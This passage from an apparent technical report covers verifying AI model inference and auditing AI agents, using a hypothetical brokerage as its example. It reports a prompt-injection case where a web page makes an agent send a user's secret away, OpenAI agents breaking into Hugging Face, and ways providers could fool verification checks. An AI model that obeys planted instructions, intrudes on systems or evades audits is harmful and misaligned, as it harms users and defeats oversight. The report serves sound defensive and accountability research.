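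Sable's proofs are cheap enough for the brokerage to prove every order. If the brokerage's agent placed 100,000 orders in a quarter, each taking one request of 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost $6,400 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per request. A single GPU working on four requests at a time would need about 73 days to produce them. Storage would be more of a problem, because separate proofs would take up about 14 terabytes, far more than the range proofs for the same orders.

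*NANOZK* creates a separate proof for each layer of the model, and the size of each proof doesn't depend on the size of the model. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead covers inference from end to end.

### What each proof covers

Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including every generated token, the random draws and the rule for when to stop. But the proof isn't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. This doesn't matter for an open model, but it rules Sable out for a provider that wants to keep its weights secret, at least until Solberg adds a further layer of proof to hide them.

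FlashProve hides the weights but checks less of the reply. According to Solberg, its default proof covers only one token, the one greedy decoding would choose given the previous 1,024. Checking a 200-token reply this way would take 200 proofs, or about half an hour on one GPU. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than greedy choice.

FlashProve also can't show that a reply is complete. If the model wrote "Buy 500 shares, but only if the client confirms", a provider could drop everything after "shares" and still have a valid proof. Solberg reports that FlashProve doesn't check random draws, but Song describes it as handling decoding with a fixed seed.

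Hiding the weights also limits how many requests a commitment can cover. A FlashProve commitment takes 39 minutes to create and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to create a new one. One brokerage needs far fewer requests than that, but a large provider could reach the limit quickly.

Anthropic's team used Claude to help write the software. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover the protocol, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the protocol is exactly the same in Lean, the paper and the running code, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

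Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses for provable inference ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve is still a prototype, and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. A brokerage that rents a closed model today therefore can't get such a proof from its provider.

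### Proving the computation that the provider really ran

Sable and FlashProve prove computations by an integer version of the model, while most providers serve a floating-point version. FlashProve's integer version of Maverick chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 7 to 9% of positions. If the two versions disagree on a reply, an honest provider cannot produce a valid proof. Song also shows that such failures can leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on hidden parts of the computation.

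FlashProve-Next is Song's attempt to solve this. Song is an independent researcher, and the system isn't an Anthropic product despite its name. It lets the provider run its usual software and works as follows:

1. While the model runs, the software records the numbers that pass between its parts. The provider commits to them in a Merkle tree.
2. After the reply is finished, random challenges select some blocks of the computation and some of the generated tokens.
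3. For each selected block, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the recorded output follows from the recorded input, give or take the rounding error allowed for that operation.

Each check starts from the recorded input, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. In Song's tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks failed the check.

The commitment also covers things the customer never sees, including the provider's instructions to the model and the model's reasoning. A provider that quietly replaced its instructions or sent an old reply to a new request would fail the check.

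By default, though, the provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. The check would catch a provider that runs a smaller model to save money, because nearly every block would be wrong. It would not protect against a provider that changes a single token to turn an order for 500 shares into one for 5,000. Song could lower the limit to 10%, which would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work required by 6.6, but that wouldn't catch a single changed token either. Song also leaves some elaborate frauds out of scope, including one that would save about 70% of the work of processing a long prompt.

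Even with checks on samples, the proofs are slow to produce. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song proposes that the provider commit to every reply and prove about 1% of them. There is also little evidence for larger models. A test on a model with 30 billion parameters covered only one component, with some of the weights public, and didn't connect the proof to the reply the customer received. The newest version still lacks a complete argument that it hides everything it should.

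### Cheaper checks for disputed replies

The regulator will rarely need to check every reply. It may be enough to store a little evidence with each one and examine it only after a complaint.

*Sampled paths.* Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to all the model's activations for a reply. The auditor picks one number in the output and checks that it follows from the numbers feeding into it. For example, if the activations are 3 and 4 and the weights are 2 and 5, the next activation has to be 26 (before the layer's non-linear function). The auditor then picks one of those inputs, checks it the same way, and continues until it reaches the prompt.

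Most checks of randomly chosen numbers in the model's computation would pass even for the wrong model, because two models' activations often differ clearly only in the late layers. Checking a path through the computation always ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the method always detected a model that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge a convincing set of activations failed. But Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forgery is hard, and their guarantee doesn't cover a model that behaves almost like the real one. The opened numbers also reveal some information about the weights.

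The auditor should choose the paths itself, because a provider that derives them from a hash can keep making small changes until the paths avoid its false numbers. Song reports that each new attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds in SLP, another system that proves only samples, so SLP needs random numbers from an outside source.

A second server can check the output by re-executing the computation. If the two servers get different results, an auditor can find out which one is right by repeating only a single step. Each server commits to its intermediate results, and the auditor asks both for the result at the halfway point. If they agree there, the error lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Halving the disputed part 30 times narrows a billion steps to one, which the auditor can compute itself.

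Anchuri and colleagues give a protocol of this kind that identifies the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The servers also have to get identical results when they run the same computation, which floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee. Song reports that Verde, which forces the operations into a fixed order, slows inference on one GPU by 58 to 98%.

Re-execution needs a second copy of the weights and the prompt, which the provider and the brokerage may refuse to send anywhere. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes putting the machines that repeat the work in a monitored facility that confidential data never leaves, even when encrypted. Inspectors have to make sure the equipment is installed correctly, but they don't have to examine the inside of the chips.

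*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lets an auditor check an output without reproducing the provider's results exactly. The provider stores a compact code for the largest activations in the model's last layer. Later, the auditor runs the recorded prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and checks whether its activations are close enough to those the provider encoded. This is faster than generating the reply again because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

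A *TOPLOC* fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so fingerprinting a 512-token reply would add about 4 kilobytes to the brokerage's log. In the tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the auditor used a different type of GPU. According to the research programme MATS, a newer method called DiFR can detect almost without error, from two tokens, whether a provider has compressed the weights to 4 bits.

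These are very good results for so little data, but the method was tested only against particular substitutions. A provider who studied it might still be able to fool it.

*Proofs for one named auditor.* A multiplication is easier to check if the auditor holds a secret. Suppose the weights form two rows, (2, 5) and (1, 3). For the activations (3, 4), the correct results are 26 and 15.

- The auditor picks a secret pair of numbers, 7 and 2, and combines the rows in advance: 7 × (2, 5) + 2 × (1, 3) = (16, 41).
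- When the results arrive, it computes 7 × 26 + 2 × 15 = 212.
- It compares this with 16 × 3 + 41 × 4, which is also 212.

A provider that reports 27 instead of 26 produces 219, not 212, and fails the check. If the provider knew the secret, it could pass with false values by reporting 28 and 8, which also give 212. So only the holder of the secret can rely on the check, and the auditor can't use it to convince a court, because the auditor could have helped to forge the results.

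*Maverick* (2026), unrelated to the Llama model of that name, uses a similar check. A customer sends the model's large multiplications to a server and verifies the results while the reply is still being generated. The server does no work beyond the inference.

The four methods differ most in who has to see what:

| Method | Who needs the weights | Who reads the prompt | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
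| Sampled paths | The auditor sees those along each path | The auditor | Nobody can forge activations that pass |
| Re-execution | Both servers | Both servers | At least one server is honest |
| Fingerprints | The auditor | The auditor | Other models leave visibly different activations |
| Secret check | The auditor, or someone it trusts, to prepare the check | The auditor | The secret stays secret |

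All of these methods would suit a brokerage that uses an open model. With a closed model, the provider would have to let an auditor or a second server use its weights. A regulator may have to require this or accept a FlashProve-style proof instead.

### From one reply to an agent's whole run

An agent calls its model several times during a task. The brokerage's agent might ask for a share price, receive it, work out an order and send it, calling the model at each stage. The regulator could have a valid proof for every call and still miss an invented price that somebody inserted between them.

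*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) creates one proof for the entire sequence of model and tool calls. A language model's calculation for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so once the run is over, the prover can put the whole transcript through the model in a single pass and prove that each token the model wrote follows from the text before it.

The results of tool calls need separate evidence, because the model didn't write them. For an outside service, the prover can add evidence much like the Web Proofs in VET. For a tool that is simply a program, the prover can prove that the program ran correctly on the given input. Both kinds of evidence become part of the final proof.

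For a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, zkAgent took about three and a half minutes to generate a proof, or 0.40 seconds per token. That is 767 times faster than zkGPT, an earlier system that needs a new proof for every token. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds, compared with more than an hour for zkGPT. Wang and colleagues also proved a real run of a coding assistant in just under 100 seconds.

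A real agent's transcript can be much longer. In one of Song's tests, a 20-turn conversation reached 18,506 tokens, which is more than Sable's longest proof covered and 18 times FlashProve's limit. The same method of proving a whole transcript at once should in principle work for larger models, but nobody has yet used it on a model of Maverick's size.

### The right model can still place the wrong order

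Suppose the brokerage's agent reads an email in which a fraudster claims that the client's cap is now $100,000. The model relies on the claim and proposes an order for $73,000. A proof of the whole run would verify, because the stated model did produce that proposal from that email. The regulator would learn that the provider hadn't swapped the model, so the brokerage couldn't blame the order on a swap.

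The proof also covers nothing after the model's output, so it remains valid even if the agent's software then ignores the cap check or sends the order twice. It would not reveal that the agent had consulted a second model that is missing from the log.

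## Who can open the record, and under what conditions

A proof that the stated model proposed the $73,000 order doesn't explain why the model proposed it. In that example, the reason was a fraudster's email about a higher cap, and somebody has to read the email to find that out. So the brokerage and the regulator need to agree in advance on what justifies opening part of the record, who holds the key, and how much each opening reveals.

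Encrypting the record doesn't settle who can open it or under what conditions. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that whoever holds the key can still read the data, and that the key holder for an audit log is the party under audit. The brokerage could read everything and then tell the regulator it had lost the key. Removing sensitive details before logging is no better, because an auditor can't tell what the firm took out.

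### What can trigger an opening

With random selection, the regulator opens a few entries every quarter whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Neither the brokerage nor the regulator should control the draw, because the brokerage could steer it away from violations and the regulator could use it as a pretext to look at a client who interests it for other reasons.

An automatic flag opens an entry when a program finds something suspicious in it, so whoever writes the program's rules decides which entries are opened. OpenAI is testing a system like this, Private Safety Processing, for business customers whose data it promises not to keep. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares the content. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting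 AI misuse* notes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI may keep for manual review. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for businesses that wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

Whoever writes a flag can misuse it by making its rule too narrow or too broad. A brokerage could write a rule so narrow that it never fires, and a government could extend a rule about order caps to clients' political donations. Outsiders who know which phrases trigger a flag can also abuse it by emailing those phrases to the agent, which forces open a client's conversation.

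A client's complaint is easier to accept as grounds for opening the record, because clients can consent to the opening of their own entries. Only those entries should be opened, or a rival could become a client and complain just to see other clients' entries. Incidents that affect many people are harder to handle, because somebody has to declare that one has happened, and the brokerage has good reasons not to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would prefer independent researchers to run or at least review these investigations.

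With a legal order, a court or an agency with statutory powers decides whether to open the record. This is the most independent trigger, but the people whose data it exposes may not find out for years. *Digital Sneak and Peek* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, describes how the Justice Department under President Biden subpoenaed financial information about hundreds of Republicans and barred the banks from telling them. In 2018, under President Trump, the department subpoenaed Apple for communications data on two Democratic members of Congress. Non-disclosure orders kept the subpoena secret until 2021.

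### Splitting the key

If several parties share the key, the brokerage can't open the record or block an opening on its own. *Secret sharing* divides a key among n holders so that any k of them can recover it, while any k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the lock picks a random number, here 5, and uses it as the slope of a line:

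f(x) = 7 + 5x

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, and each holder receives one point on the line.

| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokerage | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Regulator | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Court | 3 | 22 | 0 |

Two points determine a line, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. The brokerage and the regulator subtract their shares to get the slope, 6 − 1 = 5. They then go back one step from the brokerage's point to get 1 − 5 = −4, and add 11 to get the key, 7. The regulator and the court get a slope of 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 after adding 11. Going back two steps from the regulator's point gives them 6 − 10 = −4, which is again 7. The brokerage and the court are two steps apart, so they halve their difference, 0 − 1 = −1, or 10, to get the same slope of 5 and the same key.

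By itself, the regulator knows only that the line passes through 6 at x = 2. There is exactly one such line for each possible key from 0 to 10, so the regulator's share doesn't rule out any key. Real systems use far larger numbers, and they use a curve instead of a line if more than two holders must agree.

Any k of the n holders can open the record, and any n − k + 1 can block an opening by withholding their shares. If two of three shares are required, the regulator and the court can overrule the brokerage, and one holder can lose its share without locking the others out. A thief has to steal two shares. If all three were required, the brokerage could stop every audit by deleting its share.

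Once two holders have assembled the key, though, they can read everything it protects, including entries unrelated to the case. *TRUST* (2026), a design in which many auditors check an AI system's reasoning, avoids this by using a separate key for each step of the reasoning. An auditor gets the keys to one step and, for context, to the steps immediately before it. The holders also need to know that the brokerage gave them shares of the real key. Regular random openings of the record help, because a false key would fail on first use.

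### Releasing the key only to approved software

The holders could avoid ever seeing the key by entrusting it to a program that enforces the access rule. *Weight Custody Manifests*, an open draft specification, does something similar for model weights. A developer may want a customer to run a confidential model on the customer's own machines, but only inside approved software. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the procedure:

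1. The developer and a custodian sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved software.
2. When the customer's TEE asks for the key to the weights, the custodian's key service demands a fresh attestation and checks it against the manifest.
3. If the measurement is on the list, the service encrypts the key so that only that TEE can read it.
4. The TEE has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

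In a demonstration, the service released a key for a measurement on its approved list and refused one for a changed measurement because it wasn't on the list. The demonstration used simulated attestations and a placeholder key, so it tested the decision rule but not the protection that hardware would provide.

For the brokerage, the protected key would decrypt the record instead of the weights. The approved program would check a court's signature or a client's complaint, decrypt only the entries covered by that request, and log the access. Both the brokerage and the regulator should have to sign the manifest, since either could otherwise approve a program that decrypts everything. The key service also has to use its own stored copy of the manifest. If it accepted a manifest sent with a request, an attacker could write and sign their own.

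As with the cap check, somebody has to read the approved program's code. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that the code might contain a function that exports everything.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that runs AI models and protects user data with both split keys and attested TEEs. The data becomes readable only inside the TEEs while they repeat a computation. The service also replaces its keys periodically and rejects requests to reconstruct retired ones. Rejecting these requests limits what a thief can obtain, but it would also prevent auditors from reading old entries, so an audit system would have to keep keys for as long as anyone may need them.

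### Opening one entry at a time

Bindschaedler's group, whose Agent Flight Recorder publishes its hashes on a blockchain, lets an operator open single events. The recorder starts from one master secret and derives a key K_t for each batch t, and from that a key for each event i:

K_t = HKDF(master, t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and it works in only one direction. If the regulator is investigating three events out of a thousand, the brokerage gives it the keys to those three. The regulator decrypts each event and checks it against the published root with an inclusion proof. It can't use the three keys to find K_t or the key to any other event.

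This works only while the brokerage decides what to hand over. As Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who obtained K_t by subpoena could open every event in the batch. Smaller batches would expose fewer events. Giving each event its own random, independent key would eliminate the batch key but require storing one key per event.

A single entry can also mislead. An order for $73,000 looks like a violation without the previous entry, in which the client raised the cap to $80,000. If the brokerage chooses which neighbouring entries to include, it will pick those that help it. A fixed rule, such as *TRUST*'s rule of always including the steps immediately before, prevents the brokerage from choosing.

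Deleting old data limits what anyone who opens the record can see. *aiAuthZ* deletes data on a schedule and records each deletion in its hash chain. But nobody can fully investigate a complaint that arrives after the relevant data is deleted, so the data should be kept at least until the deadline for client complaints has passed.

### Logging every opening in public

People with the authority to open a record may abuse that authority. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) cites a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who spied on a love interest and forged judges' signatures to continue the eavesdropping for about a year. A company that receives a forged order can't easily tell that it is forged. If judges had to post a public trace of every order, the company could notice that the forged one had none.

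Records can also stay closed by accident. US courts often seal surveillance orders for a limited time, but many judges forget to unseal them, and people can't ask for a document they don't know exists. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement about 57,392 accounts, and the public knows these numbers only because Google chose to publish them.

Frankle and colleagues propose a public, append-only ledger with three kinds of entry:

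- The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which its secrecy ends.
- The agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
- The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

The public can see that someone obtained data, that the request matched an order, and when it may demand to read that order, but not whose data it was. Each time the regulator opens the brokerage's record, it could log this in the same way, with a date by which it must tell the affected clients.

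The design also produces statistics without exposing individual cases. Suppose two courts have approved 5 and 4 openings, and neither wants to disclose its number. Using remainders after division by 11 again, the first court splits 5 into the random shares 3, 9 and 4, and the second splits 4 into 8, 1 and 6. Three servers each receive one share from each court and add them, which gives 0, 10 and 10. These results add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 9, the correct total. No server learns either court's number. Frankle and colleagues use twelve servers, one for each federal appeals circuit in their design, and the numbers stay secret as long as at least one server is uncompromised.

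Even a commitment reveals some information. If a judge in a quiet district posts one, local criminals may guess that someone is watching them. An agency can reduce this risk by proving that its request matches one of last month's orders without revealing which.

A dishonest agency and a dishonest company could also agree to post nothing. Frankle and colleagues expect judges to catch this when the data is used as evidence in court, but that check fails if the agency uses the data only to find leads.

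Software can require a log entry before a record is opened. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes CORDE, a system that keeps a user's data inside a TEE by default. Before any data leaves the TEE, the program must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read, and wait for confirmation that the entry was logged. The log runs in a separate TEE, which numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number. A user who receives every entry from 1 to that number knows none is missing.

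A provider could still try to record disclosures in one log and show the user another, since both logs could run the approved software and pass attestation. CORDE therefore gives each log its own key pair. Before sending any data, the user checks that the AI service is tied to the log with the expected public key. Only approved software tied to the same log can obtain the keys to stored conversations.

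Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on 723 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The agents made about 18.5 outside calls per task. Logging each call before making it lengthened the average task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log.

This would suit the brokerage's rule against sending out client data, because each client could see exactly what the agent had sent and to whom. But CORDE doesn't prevent leaks. In one demonstration, hidden instructions on a café's web page made the agent send a user's secret to an outside address, and the user could discover this only afterwards, from the log. Users must also trust the hardware and whoever reviewed the code. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider won't do anything that leaves suspicious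 evidence, such as logging text that only the provider can decrypt.

### How many entries to open

Suppose the brokerage's record contains 10,000 actions, 50 of which broke a rule, and the regulator opens 600 at random. Each violation has a 94% chance of staying closed. The chance that all 50 do is roughly

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

so the regulator finds at least one violation about 95% of the time. The result depends heavily on how many violations there are.

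| Violations among 10,000 actions | Chance that 600 random openings reveal at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 50 | about 95% |
| 100 | 99.8% |

Finding nothing in 600 entries is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 50 actions broke the rule, but almost no evidence that none did. If only one action broke it, the regulator would have to open 9,500 entries to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random sampling is suited to detecting careless or habitual rule-breaking, but it is a poor way to find a single serious violation, such as one message that sent the whole client list to a stranger.

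The regulator can improve its chances by focusing on riskier entries. It might open all 200 messages the agent sent to addresses it had never used before, plus a random 400 of the remaining 9,800 actions. The regulator would then be certain to find the stolen client list if the list went to a new address. If the thief used an address the agent had used before, the chance of finding the list would fall from 6% to about 4%.

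Sampling 6% of the entries also exposes more than 6% of the clients, since a client can have many entries. A client with 20 entries has a 71% chance that the regulator opens at least one of them. This exposure is unnecessary for checking the order cap, since range proofs can cover every order without revealing any amounts. Sampling makes more sense for messages, whose contents a formula can't check.

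### Fix the record first, then draw the sample

If the brokerage knew which 600 entries the regulator would open, it could keep those clean and put false entries among the other 9,400. It therefore has to publish the record's Merkle root before anyone can know the sample.

The root shouldn't determine the sample, for the same reason that a provider shouldn't derive its sampled paths from a hash. Before publishing the root, the brokerage could change a random number in one entry, recompute about 14 hashes, check which entries the new root selects, and repeat until the sample contained no violations. With 50 violations, about one root in 22 would give such a sample, so the search would take a fraction of a second.

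The random choice has to come from something that the brokerage can't know when it publishes the root. One method lets both sides contribute:

1. The brokerage publishes the root and a commitment to a secret number, say 4,812.
2. The regulator announces its own number, 7,305.
3. The brokerage opens its commitment. The two numbers add up to 12,117, and the remainder after division by 10,000 is 2,117, so the regulator opens entry 2,117.

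The brokerage chose its number before it saw the regulator's, and the regulator chose without knowing the brokerage's, so neither could steer the result. This also protects clients from a regulator that wants to target one of them. In practice, both sides would use much longer numbers and hash their sum repeatedly to obtain all 600 positions. If the brokerage refuses to open its commitment or one of the selected entries, the regulator has to count that as a failed audit. Otherwise the brokerage could claim to have lost the entries that would incriminate it.

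### What access looks like today

Outside investigators of AI agents currently get whatever access the company agrees to. The best-documented case came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The parties had agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

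OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for METR's team and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised questions about the data and noted gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The team also received a large collection of the agents' messages and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

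Much remained out of reach:

- METR couldn't put questions to the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had closed the model to its own researchers as well.
- METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data.
- The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct them.
- The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to fix the problems.
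- Of more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in METR's private report, OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one.

METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. On the forum LessWrong, where METR also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could choose not to invite METR next time. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

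METR also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no sign of redaction. If OpenAI had published Merkle roots of its transcripts while the agents were running, METR could have checked for itself that nobody had altered them since. Before the incident, when neither side knew what the record would show, the two could also have agreed on the questions, the period and the right to publish.

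### A door for auditors is a door for others

A stronger right of access has its own dangers. In 2015, when British and American leaders wanted a way into encrypted communications, fifteen computer scientists and security experts replied that nobody could build one safely. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) gives three main reasons, all of which apply to a sealed audit record.

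Many secure systems provide *forward secrecy* by using a new key for each exchange and deleting it immediately afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later can't read older messages. But a system that lets an investigator look back over a year has to keep a year of data readable, and a thief who breaks in can read that data too.

Access systems also add complexity, which produces mistakes. When the US National Security Agency tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

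Finally, the keys become a target. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used the wiretapping function of a Vodafone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Preneel's *The ongoing crypto wars* adds a more recent example, in which Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, reached the systems US telephone companies maintain for lawful wiretaps.

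Abelson and colleagues also ask who would hold the keys. If a US regulator can open the brokerage's record, other countries where it has clients may demand the same access, including some countries whose courts offer little protection.

The objection also has a political version that better engineering can't answer. Once every message has to pass through an approved checking program, a government needs only an update to make the program look for something else. Critics doubt that "privacy-preserving" monitoring would stay private, because agencies would keep pressing to see more. They also point out that companies have long used trusted hardware to enforce copy protection and other restrictions against device owners.

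The technical objection is weaker for audits than for wiretaps. Abelson and colleagues note that security engineers would normally split such valuable keys or keep them offline, but that police demands for rapid access make this impractical. A regulator examining last quarter's orders can wait a week while two key holders meet. It can also usually announce an audit and log it immediately, whereas a wiretap has to stay secret while it is running. The brokerage already holds its clients' data in readable form and has to produce it when FINRA asks. For such a firm, conditional access could mean that the regulator sees less than it does now, provided it accepts the arrangement in place of its old powers.

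### Checking the process instead of the content

Many audits don't require any way to open the record, and this is the best reply to the objection. Attestation can show that every order passed through the published cap check, and range proofs can show that the amounts were within the cap. In *EigenAI*, auditors can check signatures and inclusion proofs for a sample of requests without decrypting any of them. Auditors who work this way don't need a decryption key, so they have none to lose or hand to the police. Citizens could use the same methods to check a government's own AI systems for forbidden surveillance.

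This works well for exact rules such as the cap. It works less well for the rule about client data, because proof that a filter ran doesn't show that it caught the mention of the dentist in Leeds. After a serious complaint, a person or program still has to read the messages.

It also doesn't answer the political objection, since an auditor can verify a censorship filter as easily as a safety filter. The answer to that objection depends on who may approve a new version of the checking program. If the brokerage, the regulator and a representative of the clients all had to sign each version, and a public log showed every version, a government couldn't quietly change the program's purpose. It could still pass a law that openly requires the change, and the infrastructure would already be in place.

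The case for a sealed record is therefore strongest where a firm has to keep the data anyway. A provider that deletes every prompt after answering it has no stored prompts for a thief to steal or a court to demand. Making it keep encrypted prompts for auditors would create both risks, so a regulator should first find out whether attestation and proofs can provide the information it needs.

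## An AI auditor that reads private data and returns only short answers

When an audit requires reading the agent's private messages, a language model running in a TEE could read them and give the regulator only a short answer, such as "true" or "false".

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this idea. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted, and the business wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model, a fixed instruction and two permitted outputs, YES and NO, and the model then reads the code and the database. They can write the question in ordinary English, but they have to rely on the model's judgment, which Shumailov and colleagues accept is a weaker guarantee than cryptography provides.

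Exact rules such as the order cap don't need a language model. In the same work, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, checked whether colourings of 1,000 small graphs gave connected points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time, though it more often wrote a correct program for the task. Newer models would do better, but a range proof is still more dependable for comparing an amount with $50,000.

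### Why the answers have to be short

An AI auditor that could write whole paragraphs might give away secrets while appearing to keep them. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for the number. The researchers then sent ordinary, unrelated requests and trained a small model to guess the secret from the replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, which leaked the most, they recovered a complete four-digit secret 82% of the time. With two of the other models, they did no better than chance on four-digit secrets.

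This seems to happen partly because models avoid the value they have to protect. If a model hardly ever uses a 7 when it writes unrelated numbers, the secret may well contain a 7. The attacker has to know the secret's length, and the model's instructions have to single out the secret, so an AI auditor reading thousands of messages would be a harder target. But a person checking the replies would see nothing wrong.

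Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, try to make longer answers safe. They ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on real secure hardware (Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100). The hardware protected the data from the server's owner, but the models' answers still revealed it. Hostile questions about a private document extracted sensitive details in 59 to 100% of attempts. Training the models to resist such questions and having a second model check and rewrite their answers cut this to between 1 and 3%.

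The true figures may be higher. An automatic tool decided which details were sensitive, so the figures leave out any it missed. Qwen3-8B both checked the answers and judged whether the attacks had succeeded, so it could overlook the same disclosure twice. A list of four permitted words is much easier to enforce, because a few lines of ordinary code can block any other answer.

### How an audit runs

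With the brokerage as the audited company and the regulator as the outsider, an audit in Rowstron's system, Agentic Witnessing, would go as follows:

1. *The ticket.* The brokerage signs a ticket with a random number, the time, its public key and two limits. For example, the regulator may ask 40 questions, and the AI auditor may make 50 requests for data per question.
2. *The start.* The brokerage starts the AI auditor in a TEE, whose attestation also covers the ticket. The program's source code is public, so both sides can inspect it.
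3. *The file hashes.* The brokerage hashes every file and signs the list. A hash of the list and the ticket starts a hash chain.
4. *The question.* The regulator checks the attestation, opens an encrypted connection directly to the AI auditor and asks something like "Did any message sent outside the firm in June identify a client?"
5. *The inspection.* The AI auditor can list files, search them and read them. It compares each file it reads with the list and stops the audit if the hashes differ. Each request and reply extends the chain, and both sides sign as they go, so neither can later deny what the AI auditor saw.
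6. *The certificate.* The AI auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The brokerage signs this answer together with the latest hash, and the AI auditor adds the question and its own signature. The regulator receives the result as a certificate.
7. *The detailed report.* At the end, both sides get the AI auditor's full log, including its reasoning, in a form that only the brokerage can decrypt.

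The regulator can use its own AI agent to split a broad question into smaller ones and combine the answers. This agent doesn't see the AI auditor's reasons, so it has to base each follow-up question on the one-word answers it has already received.

The sixth step lets the brokerage see each answer before the regulator has a certificate, so the brokerage could refuse to sign an unfavorable answer. The regulator should therefore treat an unfinished audit as a failed one.

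The limit on data requests also makes a reassuring answer less reliable. If the brokerage stores each message in a separate file, the AI auditor can open at most 50 messages per question, and it has to find the right ones with a search tool that the brokerage runs. According to Rowstron, the AI auditor can notice if it opens a file that an earlier search should have returned. That would expose a firm that hides a file it later needs the AI auditor to read, but not one that leaves an incriminating message out of the search results if the AI auditor never opens that message. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the brokerage to put each day's messages in one file, so that the AI auditor can read them all.

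The brokerage also sees which files the AI auditor opens, and can often guess from this which client has complained. In a test by Duddu and He, an observer who knew which records a model had opened could pick out the relevant one 63% of the time. Having the model read every record cut this to 5%, but took about 27 times as long with just 80 records.

The hashes show that the files didn't change during the audit, but not that they were genuine at the start. *πCreds* (2026) describes a system in which a program in a TEE logs into a source such as a bank, fetches the documents itself and has a language model judge them. An AI auditor could collect the brokerage's orders from the exchange in the same way.

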